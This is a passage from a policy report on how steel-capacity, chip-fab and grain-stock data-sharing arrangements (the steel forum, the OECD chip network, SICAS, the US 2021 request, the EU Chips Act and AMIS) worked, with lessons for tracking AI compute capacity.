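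Other series hardly change. The OECD gives Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours the same combined capacity, 114.3 million tonnes, for each year from 2022 to 2024, while Russia and Ukraine were at war. It gives China 1,141.5 million tonnes for both 2023 and 2024. Unchanged figures may mean that openings and closures cancelled out, or that nobody outside the countries concerned heard about them.

China's rules on replacing old steel mills show what a government could have told the forum. From 2021, a company that wanted to build a new furnace generally had to close more capacity than it opened. Many of the furnaces that companies closed were already idle or barely running, so nominal capacity fell but the closures removed little actual production. China suspended the scheme in 2024. A draft of new rules from October 2025 would count a closure only if the owner could prove sustained operation,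 and would require blast-furnace mills to close 1.5 tonnes of capacity for every new tonne. An outside researcher can record that a furnace has closed, but the ministry that approved the swap is much better placed to know how long it had been idle. While China was a member, other governments could at least ask it about this. An AI operator under a cap could similarly retire unplugged servers to make room for new ones.

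### Following the surplus

The forum's founders wanted to reduce the surplus, but by 2028 it may return to its starting level. The table gives each figure as originally published, except for 2016, where it gives the revised figure. Later revisions mean the rows do not form one consistent series.

| Year | World surplus, million tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 737 | Forum's Berlin report, 2017 |
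| 2016, revised | about 648 | Same demand, with the OECD's 2018 capacity estimate |
| 2019 | 440 | OECD figure cited in October 2019 |
| 2020 | at least 606 | Forum's forecast, October 2020 |
| 2024 | 601 | Forum's statement, October 2025 |
| 2025 | 640 | OECD, 2026 |
| 2026 | over 700 | OECD Steel Committee's forecast, November 2026 |
| 2028 | 745 | OECD projection, 2026 |

China's excess steel capacity has barely changed since 2015, when Cardenas (2019), in *Death of the Zombie Steel Firms and Reduction of Steel Excess Capacity*, put it at 350 million tonnes, half the world's total. The OECD put China's share at 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Applying that share to the full-year global total of 640 million tonnes gives about 346 million.

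Better data would probably not have kept China in the forum. An error of 100 million tonnes, about the largest that the OECD's revisions suggest, would still have left a surplus of several hundred million tonnes in every year of the table. China did not deny that the glut existed, but it disputed the cause and how to divide the work of reducing it, and more accurate capacity figures could not have settled either dispute. The forum could publish figures and make recommendations, but it could not make a member close a mill or withdraw a subsidy.

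The choice of indicator did some harm, though, because surplus is capacity minus demand and can shrink without any mill closing. World capacity was, if anything, higher in 2019 than in 2016, so the improvement that China pointed to in Tokyo must have come mainly from stronger demand. Since 2021, weaker demand has enlarged the surplus. Capacity grew by only 1.3 per cent in four years, but the OECD's *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (2026) reports that demand fell four years in a row. Members also had no shared target for cuts, and so no common way to judge whether the forum had done its job. Demand for AI computing is even harder to forecast than demand for steel, so a compute forum could defend a capacity figure more easily than a surplus figure.

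### The Milwaukee Framework

On 30 September 2026 the forum's members, meeting in Milwaukee under US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, agreed on a framework for joint action. IANS's *US-led steel forum targets global overcapacity* (2026) reports that they promised to work through their national legal systems to reduce and eliminate subsidies that distort the market. Most of the other commitments concern trade. Members foresee more investigations of dumped and subsidised imports, safeguard measures against import surges, and joint efforts to catch exporters who avoid duties by sending steel through third countries. Oral's *Türkiye dahil 28 ekonomi çelikte ortak cephe kurdu* (2026), in the Turkish business daily Dünya, presents the agreement as a common front against Chinese pressure.

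The framework also asks governments to collect "melt and pour" data, which identify the country where steel was first made in liquid form in a furnace and cast into its first solid shape. Ordinary trade records can hide this, because a company can ship Chinese slabs to Southeast Asia, roll them there and sell the result as a local product. Chinese exports of semi-finished steel to the region rose by 300 per cent in 2025.

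The OECD looked for such rerouting in more than 260 combinations of product and country in which rich countries had opened cases against China. In 88 of them, Chinese exports of the same product to Southeast Asia rose afterwards. In 51 of those, Southeast Asian exports of that product to OECD countries then rose too. This pattern suggests rerouting, but some of the increase could have come from the region's own growing mills. A record of where the steel in each shipment was melted would help separate the two explanations.

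Melt-and-pour data suit a forum that has lost its main producer, because importers supply them at the border without China's consent. But importers rely on their suppliers' paperwork to know where the steel was melted. The data also cover only steel that crosses a border, which in 2019 was 7 per cent of Chinese output by China's own figure, and they do not show idle mills.

### The same idea for cars, batteries and chips

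G20 trade ministers were in Milwaukee at the same time, and some of them signed a wider declaration, USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026). The signatories were Argentina, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Poland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not sign, and neither did Brazil, which belongs to the steel forum. India signed even though it had stepped back from the forum.

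The ministers named five sectors to start with: cars and electric vehicles, batteries, chemicals, solar panels and "foundational semiconductors", meaning chips made with older manufacturing processes. They plan a separate platform for each. Officials promised to meet before December 2026 to draft terms of reference, share non-confidential data and identify gaps, drawing on the OECD, which already keeps a database of chip factories.

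The chip platform would not count AI compute, since the most advanced AI chips come from newer processes. It is still the closest thing to a government forum on chip capacity to come out of the steel experience. Unlike the steel forum, which began with China as a co-chair and with plant-level returns behind a password, the new platforms begin without China and with data that governments are willing to make public. They may be easier to keep going, but they will have to estimate capacity in China, the country that most worries their members.

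### Did blame drive China away?

One reading of this history is that China left because the forum tied its statistics to accusations against it. Chinese statements give this reading some support. Li said in Berlin that overcapacity was not "a problem unique to one country", and the ministry repeated in Tokyo that the burden should not fall on China alone. The American statement in Tokyo described participation as a signal of commitment to market-based outcomes. By that definition, China would have had to accept the American account of the problem in order to stay.

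The timing fits that explanation less well. Governments were blaming China before the forum existed, yet China joined, co-chaired it, and sent plant-level data for three years. After the American attack in Paris, China stayed until the mandate was due to end and then declined to renew it. Its published case for leaving did not object to sharing data. After the Tokyo meeting, a senior Chinese official said China still supported multilateral exchanges and cooperation.

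Saudi Arabia and India also left the forum. Saudi Arabia had about half of one per cent of members' declared capacity and was hardly the main target. India had about 6 per cent, and its government, like China's, steers the steel industry. Since 2017 India has had a target of 300 million tonnes of capacity by 2030–31, which the OECD expects would exceed domestic demand by about 90 million tonnes. A forum that questioned state support would eventually have questioned that plan. This may be why India was willing to sign a statement about excess capacity in general but not to stay in a body that reviewed its own.

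China left a forum that judged industrial policy, and the forum lost China's plant data because one mandate covered both the policy judgments and the data collection. One case cannot show whether China would have stayed in a forum that only published totals. But the founders could have given the data collection its own terms of reference, with no expiry date, so that a dispute over subsidies would not automatically end the reporting. The same choice would matter even more for AI compute, because a forum would lose most of its data if the United States left, taking around three-quarters of the world's capacity out of the count.

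## Chip factories: the OECD network, industry statistics and government requests for data

The chip-factory database that the Milwaukee ministers want to draw on grew out of a shortage that began in 2020, when carmakers and electronics firms could not get enough chips and some car plants stopped work. Governments that wanted to help had little data of their own on which chips each factory, or fab, could make. They have since bought commercial data, asked companies to volunteer more, and written laws that can force them to answer.

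### The OECD's chip network

The OECD convened the Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network in 2023 so that member countries and invited economies could share market and policy information (OECD, *Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network*). OECD staff organise the meetings and do much of the preparatory work. The OECD's *Speaking the same chip language* (2024) reports that senior officials from 38 economies were taking part by November 2024. Two months earlier, the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. State Department and the OECD Lead Efforts at Semiconductor Network Meeting* (2024) described a "50-member Network". The higher number probably includes companies and other non-governmental participants. The United States pays part of the costs from a fund created by its 2022 CHIPS Act.

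China does not belong to the OECD, so it could take part only by invitation, and the OECD presents the network's data work as a matter for "like-minded economies". In 2006 China joined two older chip bodies, the World Semiconductor Council, where national industry associations meet, and the parallel meeting of governments, according to *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022). The council's *Joint Statement* (2026) still lists a Chinese delegation, alongside those of Taiwan, Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States. The council's mandate is to promote open trade, fair competition and intellectual property protection, which a country can discuss without disclosing what its factories can make.

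Unlike the steel forum, which began with plant-level returns, the chip network began by agreeing on principles for a database. The OECD lists these as trust, availability, comparability, tractability, adaptability and granularity. Availability means that the classification covers only what somebody already measures, and that the network uses existing collections instead of duplicating them. Tractability means accepting some loss of nuance to keep the classification usable. At their second meeting, in September 2023, members stressed that policymakers had to be able to understand the results, and the OECD concluded that availability and tractability should come before granularity, or detail. Detail should also not get in the way of building trust with companies, and the network can add it later if the data and money exist.

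### How the OECD built its factory database

The first results appeared in the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025). OECD staff bought fab-level data from SEMI, an industry association, and TechInsights, a research firm, rather than sending governments a questionnaire. The main source is SEMI's *World Fab Watch* for the third quarter of 2025. The two TechInsights files date from September 2024 and summer 2023. The OECD says staff then corrected and supplemented the records with company accounts, press reports, interviews and exchanges with network members.

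The resulting list has 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. A fab counts as in production from its first test wafers. The "planned" group includes both projects about to break ground and others that may not start for five years or more. The list covers only wafer fabrication, in which factories build circuits on discs of silicon, and leaves out the plants that cut up the discs and package the chips.

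To compare fabs, the OECD measures each one by the maximum number of wafers it can start in a month. Wafers come in several diameters, so staff convert them to 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents by area:

8-inch equivalents = wafers × (diameter in mm ÷ 200)²

A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer counts as 2.25 eight-inch equivalents and a 6-inch (150 mm) wafer as about 0.56. A fab that starts 40,000 twelve-inch wafers a month has a monthly capacity of 90,000 eight-inch equivalents. The unit works for any factory because it doesn't depend on the type of chip, its size or the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

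The OECD then sorts capacity by node, by the type of chip the fab's processes can produce, such as logic, memory or power chips, and by the fab's business model. A node is the label in nanometres (nm) for a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. Foundries make chips that other companies design, integrated manufacturers make their own, and a few companies, including Intel and Samsung, do both.

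Finally, staff add up the figures by economy and publish only the totals. The OECD says it needs to do this to secure the co-operation of industry and data suppliers, and its contracts forbid finer breakdowns that would reveal a single firm's figures. Because anyone can buy much of the underlying detail, aggregation protects the data suppliers' business as well as the chipmakers' secrets. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast*, for example, offers subscribers more than 1,000 fab records with capacity, spending, product type and node.

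### What the database shows, and where it is weak

Five economies (China, Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the United States) hold 87 per cent of the world's wafer capacity, and the ten largest companies hold about half, according to the OECD. If the European Union counted as one economy, it would come sixth, with about 2 million wafers a month. The table gives the three largest producers of each chip type, in millions of 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month.

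| Chip type | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and discrete | China 6.28 | Taiwan 2.42 | Japan 1.60 |
| Analog | China 3.64 | Taiwan 2.09 | United States 1.90 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23 | Taiwan 2.48 | Japan 1.24 |
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55 | United States 0.84 | China 0.39 |
| Commodity memory | Korea 4.58 | China 2.37 | Japan 2.21 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18 | China 0.92 | United States 0.67 |

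The rows do not add up to a national total, because the OECD counts a fab's entire capacity under every type of chip it can make. A fab with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month that can produce both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each row. This double counting hardly affects advanced logic, because 96 per cent of the 48 advanced-logic fabs make nothing else. Only about a quarter of the fabs that can make mature logic are limited to it. The OECD assigned 810 fabs to types but could not assign another 375.

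Capacity planned or under construction is distributed differently from existing capacity. In advanced logic, the United States is adding 0.62 million wafers a month and Taiwan 0.47 million. In mature logic, China is adding 0.81 million, three times as much as Japan and Germany together. The Milwaukee statement covers these older chips, and the OECD says it cannot easily tell whether there is excess capacity in them. Many of the fabs can switch between products as the market changes, so spare capacity for one chip may become supply of another. The OECD plans to study the question by combining the factory data with data on demand.

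Commercial data suppliers disagree on basic facts. Samsung's website offers foundry customers eleven logic nodes, from 3 nm to 180 nm. SEMI's dataset lists five for the same business and TechInsights' lists eight, and only 3 nm and 28 nm appear on all three lists. SEMI gives each fab a single node, often the most advanced one it can run, so an old fab with one modern line can look entirely modern. This inflates the figures for the smallest nodes, which matter most for AI.

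The database probably understates China's capacity. Chinese companies have little reason to publicise capacity and utilisation while other governments accuse them of building too much, and the data suppliers have sometimes added Chinese fabs only after the press reported them. The suppliers also fill gaps with educated guesses, so the OECD could not calculate meaningful margins of error. The steel forum's returns could show that outside estimates of China's mills were close, but the chip network has no Chinese return for the same comparison.

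### The industry's own statistics and why they ended

The OECD's database records the most that fabs could produce, but not how much of that capacity they use. For years the industry published both. Chipmakers sent their figures to a programme called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published the combined totals every quarter. EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) reported that the final issue, covering the fourth quarter of 2011, came out on 29 February 2012. Fabs ran at 86.2 per cent of capacity that quarter, down from 92.9 per cent a year earlier.

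The programme ended because three Taiwanese companies left: the foundries TSMC and UMC and the memory maker Nanya. Their data were missing from the second quarter of 2011, which made most comparisons with earlier quarters invalid, according to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011). The analyst Bill McClean estimated that SICAS covered 88 per cent of world capacity in the 1990s. Coverage had fallen to 70 per cent before the Taiwanese firms withdrew and dropped to 57 per cent afterwards.

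TSMC said that detailed capacity figures, such as those by node and type of technology, were trade secrets. UMC left the survey because TSMC had left. UMC said that as the only Taiwanese foundry remaining, it would have been "a data pool of one".

UMC's remark points to a limit on any pooled statistic. If two companies contribute to a published total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. If only one contributes, the total is that company's figure. When a large contributor leaves, the others therefore lose protection and have a reason to leave too. Statistical offices commonly withhold any total with fewer than three contributors, but the more totals they withhold, the less information the statistics provide about a concentrated industry.

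AI computing is similarly concentrated. A total for the United States would combine the capacity of at least the five large cloud companies, which might be enough to hide each company's figure. In a country with one large AI data centre, the national total would reveal that site's capacity. A forum would have to group such countries into regional totals or persuade the operators to accept disclosure.

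Companies also lost little by leaving SICAS, since anyone could read its totals. SEMI runs other data programmes on stricter terms, mainly for suppliers to the chip industry. Companies get the final report in return for submitting data every month or quarter, and SEMI says most of these programmes cover more than 80 per cent of the industry. SEMI does not track suppliers' market shares, which removes one of the main reasons for a company to stay out.

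Some data remained available after SICAS ended. TSMC kept publishing general figures on utilisation with its quarterly results. Listed companies have to tell investors something about their factories, and outsiders can combine these disclosures, though each company chooses its own definitions. Brian Toohey, president of the trade association, said in *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* that it was also looking for a way to keep reporting capacity and utilisation.

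### Washington asks the chipmakers, 2021

During the chip shortage, the US government asked companies directly for information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, issued its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* on 24 September 2021. It invited chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers, American or foreign, to answer a questionnaire by 8 November, with 13 questions for producers and 13 for users.

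Producers had to say which nodes and types of chip they could make, how long orders took and how many days of stock they held. They also had to say whether they had spare capacity, what kept them from filling it and whether they planned to expand. For the products with the largest order backlogs, the bureau asked for the past month's sales, the place of manufacture, the three biggest customers and each customer's share. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

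Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that the government had "other tools in our tool box". She meant in particular the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. The Korea Times reported that Korea's trade ministry publicly expressed "grave concerns" and that Yeo Han-koo, the trade minister, called the request vast and said it covered trade secrets (Kim, 2021). Taiwan's government said it would back its companies against "unreasonable requests", according to Reuters (2021).

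Companies had commercial reasons to withhold data. Many devices use the same memory chip, so buyers who knew a manufacturer's stocks and prices could bargain harder. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, also quoted an analyst who saw geopolitical risk in telling Washington about Chinese customers. He was probably right to worry, because the bureau also administers export controls.

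Most of the large producers answered the US request without naming their customers. Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to name them, according to The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021), and SK hynix said it had protected its customers' trust. Israel's Tower Semiconductor described its customers only by industry. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, left most columns blank and attached a confidential data sheet.

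TSMC filed one public document and two restricted ones. The public one included the shares of different chip types in TSMC's production and some revenue figures, but no customer names, inventories or bottlenecks, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The restricted files may have contained more, but TSMC said they contained no customer-specific information either.

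Only 23 companies had filed by the deadline. The total later passed 150 and included nearly every major chip producer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022). Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Median demand for the chips buyers highlighted rose by up to 17 per cent over the same period. The department also identified the scarcest products, mostly chips made on old nodes, such as microcontrollers at 40 to 250 nm.

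These results helped to locate the shortage, but they describe the worst cases. Buyers chose which chips to report on, so the 5-day figure does not measure stocks of chips in general. The published summary gives no capacity figures by company or country. The department took its utilisation figure, above 90 per cent, from a Semiconductor Industry Association report and not from its own questionnaire. It said it was still pursuing companies that had not answered or had given little detail.

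The threat of compulsion seems to have brought in more replies, but not the information companies most wanted to protect. A government with less power over chipmakers than the United States would probably have learned less.

### Europe's power to compel answers

The third part of the EU's 2023 Chips Act set up a system for monitoring the semiconductor industry and responding to crises, run by the Commission and a new European Semiconductor Board (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Outside a crisis, the Commission maps the industry using public and commercial data, asks companies to provide any missing information voluntarily, and watches for early warning signs such as price surges.

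The Commission can compel companies to act only in a crisis, which the law defines as a shortage severe enough to seriously harm critical sectors such as energy, health or defence. The Commission must propose the crisis stage, and EU governments must approve it by qualified majority. The Commission can then demand information from companies, order some factories to fill certain customers' orders first, and buy chips on behalf of member states.

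Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) notes that the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis before it can propose the crisis stage, and that the 2026 draft revision keeps the 2023 procedure for proposing it. But under the 2023 law, the Commission could not force companies to supply evidence until the crisis stage had begun.

The powers have had little use. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found some progress in monitoring but judged that the crisis mechanisms were not yet ready for deployment. When the Commission proposed a replacement law in June 2026, it conceded "significant gaps" in the Union's ability to deal with supply crises (*Chips Act 2.0*, 2026). The practical experience it cited was a simulation exercise with member states in 2025. By the time of the proposal, a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over the chipmaker Nexperia had interrupted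 supplies to European industry. Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem* reports that the existing system, which relies heavily on voluntary sharing outside crises, does not yield enough timely information.

The draft would let the Commission demand answers earlier, once a national authority has raised an alert. A company that gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers could face a fine of up to €300,000, or €50,000 if it is small. Even the larger fine is trivial for large chipmakers, since TSMC made about that much profit every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2021, when its profit totalled $5.6 billion.

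The Commission also wants companies to build a shared online model of the supply chain. They would contribute aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive and receive risk analyses and early warnings. Joining would be compulsory for production facilities with special EU status and voluntary for the rest. Participants would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests, which gives companies a reason to join but could also let them replace detailed answers with aggregated ones.

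Under the draft's crisis rules, a company that receives a demand from a non-EU government for information on its chip business must give the Commission both the request and whatever it supplied. If such a rule had been in force, and a crisis declared, when the US government made its request in 2021, the Commission could have obtained copies of the files that European chipmakers sent. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the draft, and the text may change.

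### What voluntary, purchased and compelled data are good for

| Arrangement | How it gets data | Coverage | What outsiders see | Protection for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICAS, until 2011 | Companies volunteer it | 88 per cent of world capacity at first, 57 per cent at the end | Quarterly capacity and utilisation totals | Pooling, and freedom to leave |
| OECD database, 2025 | Staff buy it and add desk research | 1,433 fabs, with China probably undercounted | Totals by economy, node, chip type and business model | Aggregation under the suppliers' contracts |
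| US request, 2021 | Companies volunteer it under threat of compulsion | More than 150 replies, including nearly all major producers | Medians and a list of scarce products | Confidential filings, and blanks where companies objected |
| EU draft, 2026 | The Commission demands it after an alert or in a crisis | Companies in the chip supply chain | No results yet | Requests limited to what is necessary, with an exception for national security |

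Purchased data have the best coverage because only the buyer and the supplier have to agree. Suppliers also keep updating their files when governments are in dispute. However, buyers cannot make suppliers collect new information, and the OECD found that the existing files lack the technical detail policymakers need. A compute forum would naturally start with purchased data for countries that refuse to report.

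Voluntary reporting can produce better figures than a supplier's guess, especially on utilisation, as long as the largest companies take part. SICAS lost its value when three companies left. A forum that relied on voluntary reports from a handful of cloud companies would run the same risk, and it would need to offer them something they would lose by leaving.

Governments could in principle obtain the order books that chipmakers withheld from Washington only by compelling firms to disclose them, and their power to do so is limited by jurisdiction. The EU makes less than 10 per cent of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, so it would learn little about the supply of AI chips even if its own factories answered perfectly. A network such as the OECD's could help if members with compulsory powers agreed to share their results and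 national confidentiality rules allowed it.

### Why factory capacity does not show how many AI chips exist

A fab that can make AI chips usually makes other things as well. The OECD's most advanced category, below 6 nm, covers AI accelerators along with phone processors and the main processors of laptops and servers. Wafer capacity does not show how a foundry divides its lines among them, and the foundry can change the division from one quarter to the next. The number of AI chips a fab produces in a month is

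wafers started × share of wafers for AI chips × chips per wafer × yield.

The OECD's database gives at best an upper limit for the first term, and the other terms can vary widely. For example, after allowing for waste at the round edge, a 12-inch wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, close to the size of the H100's processor. The same wafer could hold more than 600 phone chips of 100 square millimetres.

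Large chips also fail more often, because each is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of the phone chips would work but only 45 per cent of the AI chips. Halving the defects would raise the AI chip's yield to 67 per cent. Manufacturers can do better than the model by switching off the faulty part of a chip and selling the rest.

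Suppose a fab starts 10,000 twelve-inch wafers a month, or 22,500 in the OECD's unit. If it uses 20 per cent of them for AI chips and has the higher defect rate, it makes about 58,000 working AI chips a month. If it uses 60 per cent and has the lower defect rate, it makes about 260,000. The database would show the same capacity in both cases.

Treating capacity as a ceiling on AI chip output does not help much either. The OECD's figures for advanced logic in Taiwan, the United States and China total 2.78 million wafers a month, equivalent to about 1.24 million twelve-inch wafers. At 65 chips per wafer and a 45 per cent yield, that capacity could on paper produce 36 million H100-sized chips a month, more than double the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026 (15 million H100-equivalents). The ceiling is too high to be useful because "advanced logic" begins at 20 nm and includes many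 lines that cannot make a modern AI chip. Counting only lines below 6 nm would give a tighter ceiling, but it would still include the capacity used for phone chips.

Besides the processor, leading AI chips need stacks of fast memory, which come from memory fabs, and specialised packaging to join the parts together. A shortage of either can hold up production even when the logic fab is running at full speed. The OECD's database does not yet cover packaging, and the OECD itself considers wafer capacity alone an increasingly inadequate measure.

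Even a perfect count of chips at the factory would not tell a forum where they end up, which it would need to know to track computing capacity. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, while the data centres that use them are largely in the United States and China. Estimates based on chip sales come closer to showing where the chips are used.

Foundries know how many wafers they process for each customer and product. With those figures for the companies that design AI chips, a forum could calculate output quite closely. The 2021 questionnaire made a similar request, for the three largest customers for each scarce product, but TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, declined to name any.

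## Grain stocks: the Agricultural Market Information System

Grain traders, like chipmakers, have commercial reasons to hide their stocks, but governments have pooled grain figures through the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) since 2011. Its members include China, India and Saudi Arabia, the three countries whose exit from the steel forum removed most of the capacity it counted.

### Why the G20 wanted grain figures

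World food prices surged in 2007–08 and again in 2010–11. Several governments abruptly restricted grain exports, which added to the panic. Economists still argue about the causes, but most agree that better information and coordination could have softened some of the price swings, according to Rural 21's *AMIS* (2023), an article by the system's project manager, Denis Drechsler.

The G20's *Action Plan on Food Price Volatility and Agriculture*, which agriculture ministers adopted in Paris in June 2011, created AMIS. Members promised to disclose reliable, timely and comparable data and to improve their data collection where necessary. The ministers saw private companies as the key to data on stocks, so they urged companies to take part and promised to protect commercial secrets. The AMIS mandate places no requirements on how much grain governments grow, store or sell. The plan's firmest promise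 on trade, to lift export restrictions on food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, was separate from AMIS.

AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its first 28 participants were the G20 members, Spain and seven invited countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines, Thailand, Ukraine and Vietnam. Together they grow at least 80 per cent of the world's output of the four crops, according to *农产品市场信息系统（AMIS）* (2018), a progress report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO houses the secretariat in Rome, and bodies such as the World Bank, the OECD and the International Grains Council share the work. Technical experts from member governments meet twice a year as the Global Food Market Information Group, and senior officials meet as the Rapid Response Forum.

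### From national returns to the Market Monitor

Each government names a technical contact, or focal point, who sends the secretariat regular updates of the country's supply and demand for each crop. These take the form of a balance:

closing stocks = opening stocks + production + imports − domestic use − exports

Staff request the figures monthly and follow up by phone, email and sometimes in person. They rework the figures so that every country's balance follows the same method. According to Drechsler, they also filter out possible political bias and fill gaps for countries that lack the capacity to produce a figure. The steel forum, by contrast, published what its members had provided or confirmed.

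Next, staff compare the balances with other agencies' estimates. The FAO, the International Grains Council and the US Department of Agriculture all published world figures before AMIS existed, and their numbers sometimes conflicted. The secretariat consults these agencies and tries to explain any remaining differences. It can also draw on GEOGLAM, a crop-monitoring network that uses satellite data and joined the secretariat in 2016.

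AMIS publishes the results in its *Market Monitor*, which comes out ten times a year, and in a public database. The papers for members' meetings stay on a restricted website.

*Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record* (Good, 2026) reports that, in the December 2026 issue, AMIS cut its forecast of Russian wheat exports by 1 million tonnes and raised its forecast of Russian stocks by the same amount. AMIS did not need to observe the extra wheat, because wheat that Russia does not export or use must still be in storage. In the same issue, AMIS also forecast record world wheat stocks at the end of the 2026–27 season, even after downward revisions for Brazil, Canada and China.

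### Stocks, the weakest figure

Governments can estimate harvests from field surveys and satellite images, and customs officers record exports. Stocks are harder to count because they are scattered among farms, traders, mills and state reserves, and private owners have little reason to report them. Analysts therefore often calculate stocks by subtracting use and exports from total supply, so any error in those figures ends up in the stock figure. Because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, the errors can accumulate.

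Suppose a country harvests 260 million tonnes of maize a year, uses all of it, and keeps another 150 million tonnes in storage. Its statisticians measure use correctly but record a harvest of only 250 million. Recorded stocks then fall by 10 million tonnes a year, and after ten years they stand at 50 million tonnes, although the country still has 150 million. A 4 per cent error in output has left two-thirds of the stock out of the records. The ratio of stocks to annual use, which traders watch as a sign of scarcity, appears to be 19 per cent when it is really 58 per cent.

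China is the hardest case because it is one of the largest growers and keeps the size of its state reserves confidential. In 2018 its statistics bureau used a new agricultural census to raise its figures for past maize harvests. Forecasters then had to decide how much of the newly recorded maize farmers had fed to animals and how much was still in store. They sharply raised their estimates of Chinese, and therefore world, stocks, although the actual amount of maize had not changed.

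AMIS had already worked on this problem. It held an expert meeting on calculating stocks in London in 2014 and a workshop in Beijing in July 2015 on China's stocks and consumption, and in 2017 it published guidelines for stock surveys. According to the FAO's report, the work helped China understand its supply better. But the big correction came from China's own census. Similarly, the steel forum learned about the induction furnaces only when the Chinese government closed them.

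Researchers and the FAO disagree about whether AMIS has improved the stock figures. *Can the Agricultural Market Information System help to reduce food price volatility* (Brockhaus and Kalkuhl, 2014) compared estimates from different sources and found large differences, especially for stocks. During the 2012–13 season, the estimates tended to move together without converging. Four years later, the FAO reported that the main agencies' estimates had converged, with the greatest improvement for stocks.

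Both findings could be right, since AMIS was barely a year old in 2012–13. The FAO is also judging a system it hosts, using estimates that include its own. Convergence between estimates does not prove they are accurate when they rely on the same official data, as they did for Chinese steel and, before 2018, for Chinese maize.

The same problem would affect any estimate of AI compute that adds up chip sales over several years and subtracts retired chips. A small, steady error in sales or in the assumed life of a chip would build up in the total. But chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, so an outsider has a better chance of checking the total directly than with grain.

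### The Rapid Response Forum in two crises

The Rapid Response Forum first met in Mexico City in April 2012. It then met once a year up to February 2017, in Washington, Canberra, London, Washington again and Berlin. It can also hold extraordinary meetings when markets are in trouble.

AMIS faced its first test within months. In 2012 drought cut the North American maize and soybean harvests, while heat and dry weather threatened wheat in southern Europe. Outsiders urged the G20 to act. AMIS members discussed the market and decided against an emergency meeting because they thought one would alarm traders. According to the FAO, they also rejected hasty measures such as export bans.

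The FAO treats this episode as evidence that the system can prevent instability, but the report does not show that any member had been about to ban exports. Governments also remembered how badly the bans of 2007–08 had worked, and might have refrained from new ones even without AMIS.

The forum did hold an extraordinary meeting on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries, which are major exporters of wheat and maize, sent representatives. Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* lists 18 participants, who reviewed prices, supplies and possible disruptions. They agreed to keep sharing data and stressed the importance of "avoiding any measures that would disrupt global food trade". The statement named no country and was not binding. China and India are not on the list, and India banned most wheat exports that May.

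Food prices surged in 2021–22 despite AMIS. Drechsler attributes the surge to strong demand after the pandemic, transport bottlenecks, expensive energy and fertiliser, and the war in Ukraine. He argues that the system still helped, because governments imposed fewer and shorter trade restrictions than in the earlier crisis, and he says the forum's joint messages fed into G20 and G7 decisions. However, he runs the system and gives no count of the restrictions. By his own account, prices fell largely because Ukraine could export some grain again and farmers were expected to plant more, neither of which depended on AMIS.

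### Did it calm prices?

AMIS's supporters have made stronger claims. According to a 2016 presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, food prices and their volatility were much lower than in 2007–2011 (UNCTAD, 2016). Maximo Torero, the FAO's chief economist, said in 2024 that AMIS had helped prevent unexpected price rises, the Food Security Portal reported.

Comparing prices before and after 2011 cannot show whether the Agricultural Market Information System reduced volatility, because much else changed. Brockhaus and Kalkuhl used a panel regression, a statistical method that follows several series over time, and found that food price volatility was correlated with swings in the oil price, the ratio of stocks to use, shocks to production and uncertainty about supply and demand. Oil prices, harvests and stocks can all improve without help from an information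 system.

The correlation with uncertainty fits the case for AMIS. In the researchers' theoretical model, uncertainty about supply and demand sets an upper limit on price volatility, so better data could reduce that limit. But reducing the limit does not guarantee calmer prices, and the regression did not compare markets with and without AMIS. The researchers judged that AMIS had had limited success so far, because governments were reluctant to share data and the private sector was largely excluded.

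According to the FAO, two independent evaluations of donor-funded AMIS projects found the work highly relevant and of good quality. These findings provide little evidence about prices, and the FAO conceded in 2018 that it was hard to judge whether AMIS had met its goal, because no major market upheaval had occurred since its launch.

The evidence that national statistics improved is more concrete. The FAO reports that Russia and Ukraine greatly improved their balances, Indonesia adjusted its maize forecasts, South Africa began assessing its market regularly, and the European Union started compiling monthly balances because AMIS asked for them.

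### Money and standing

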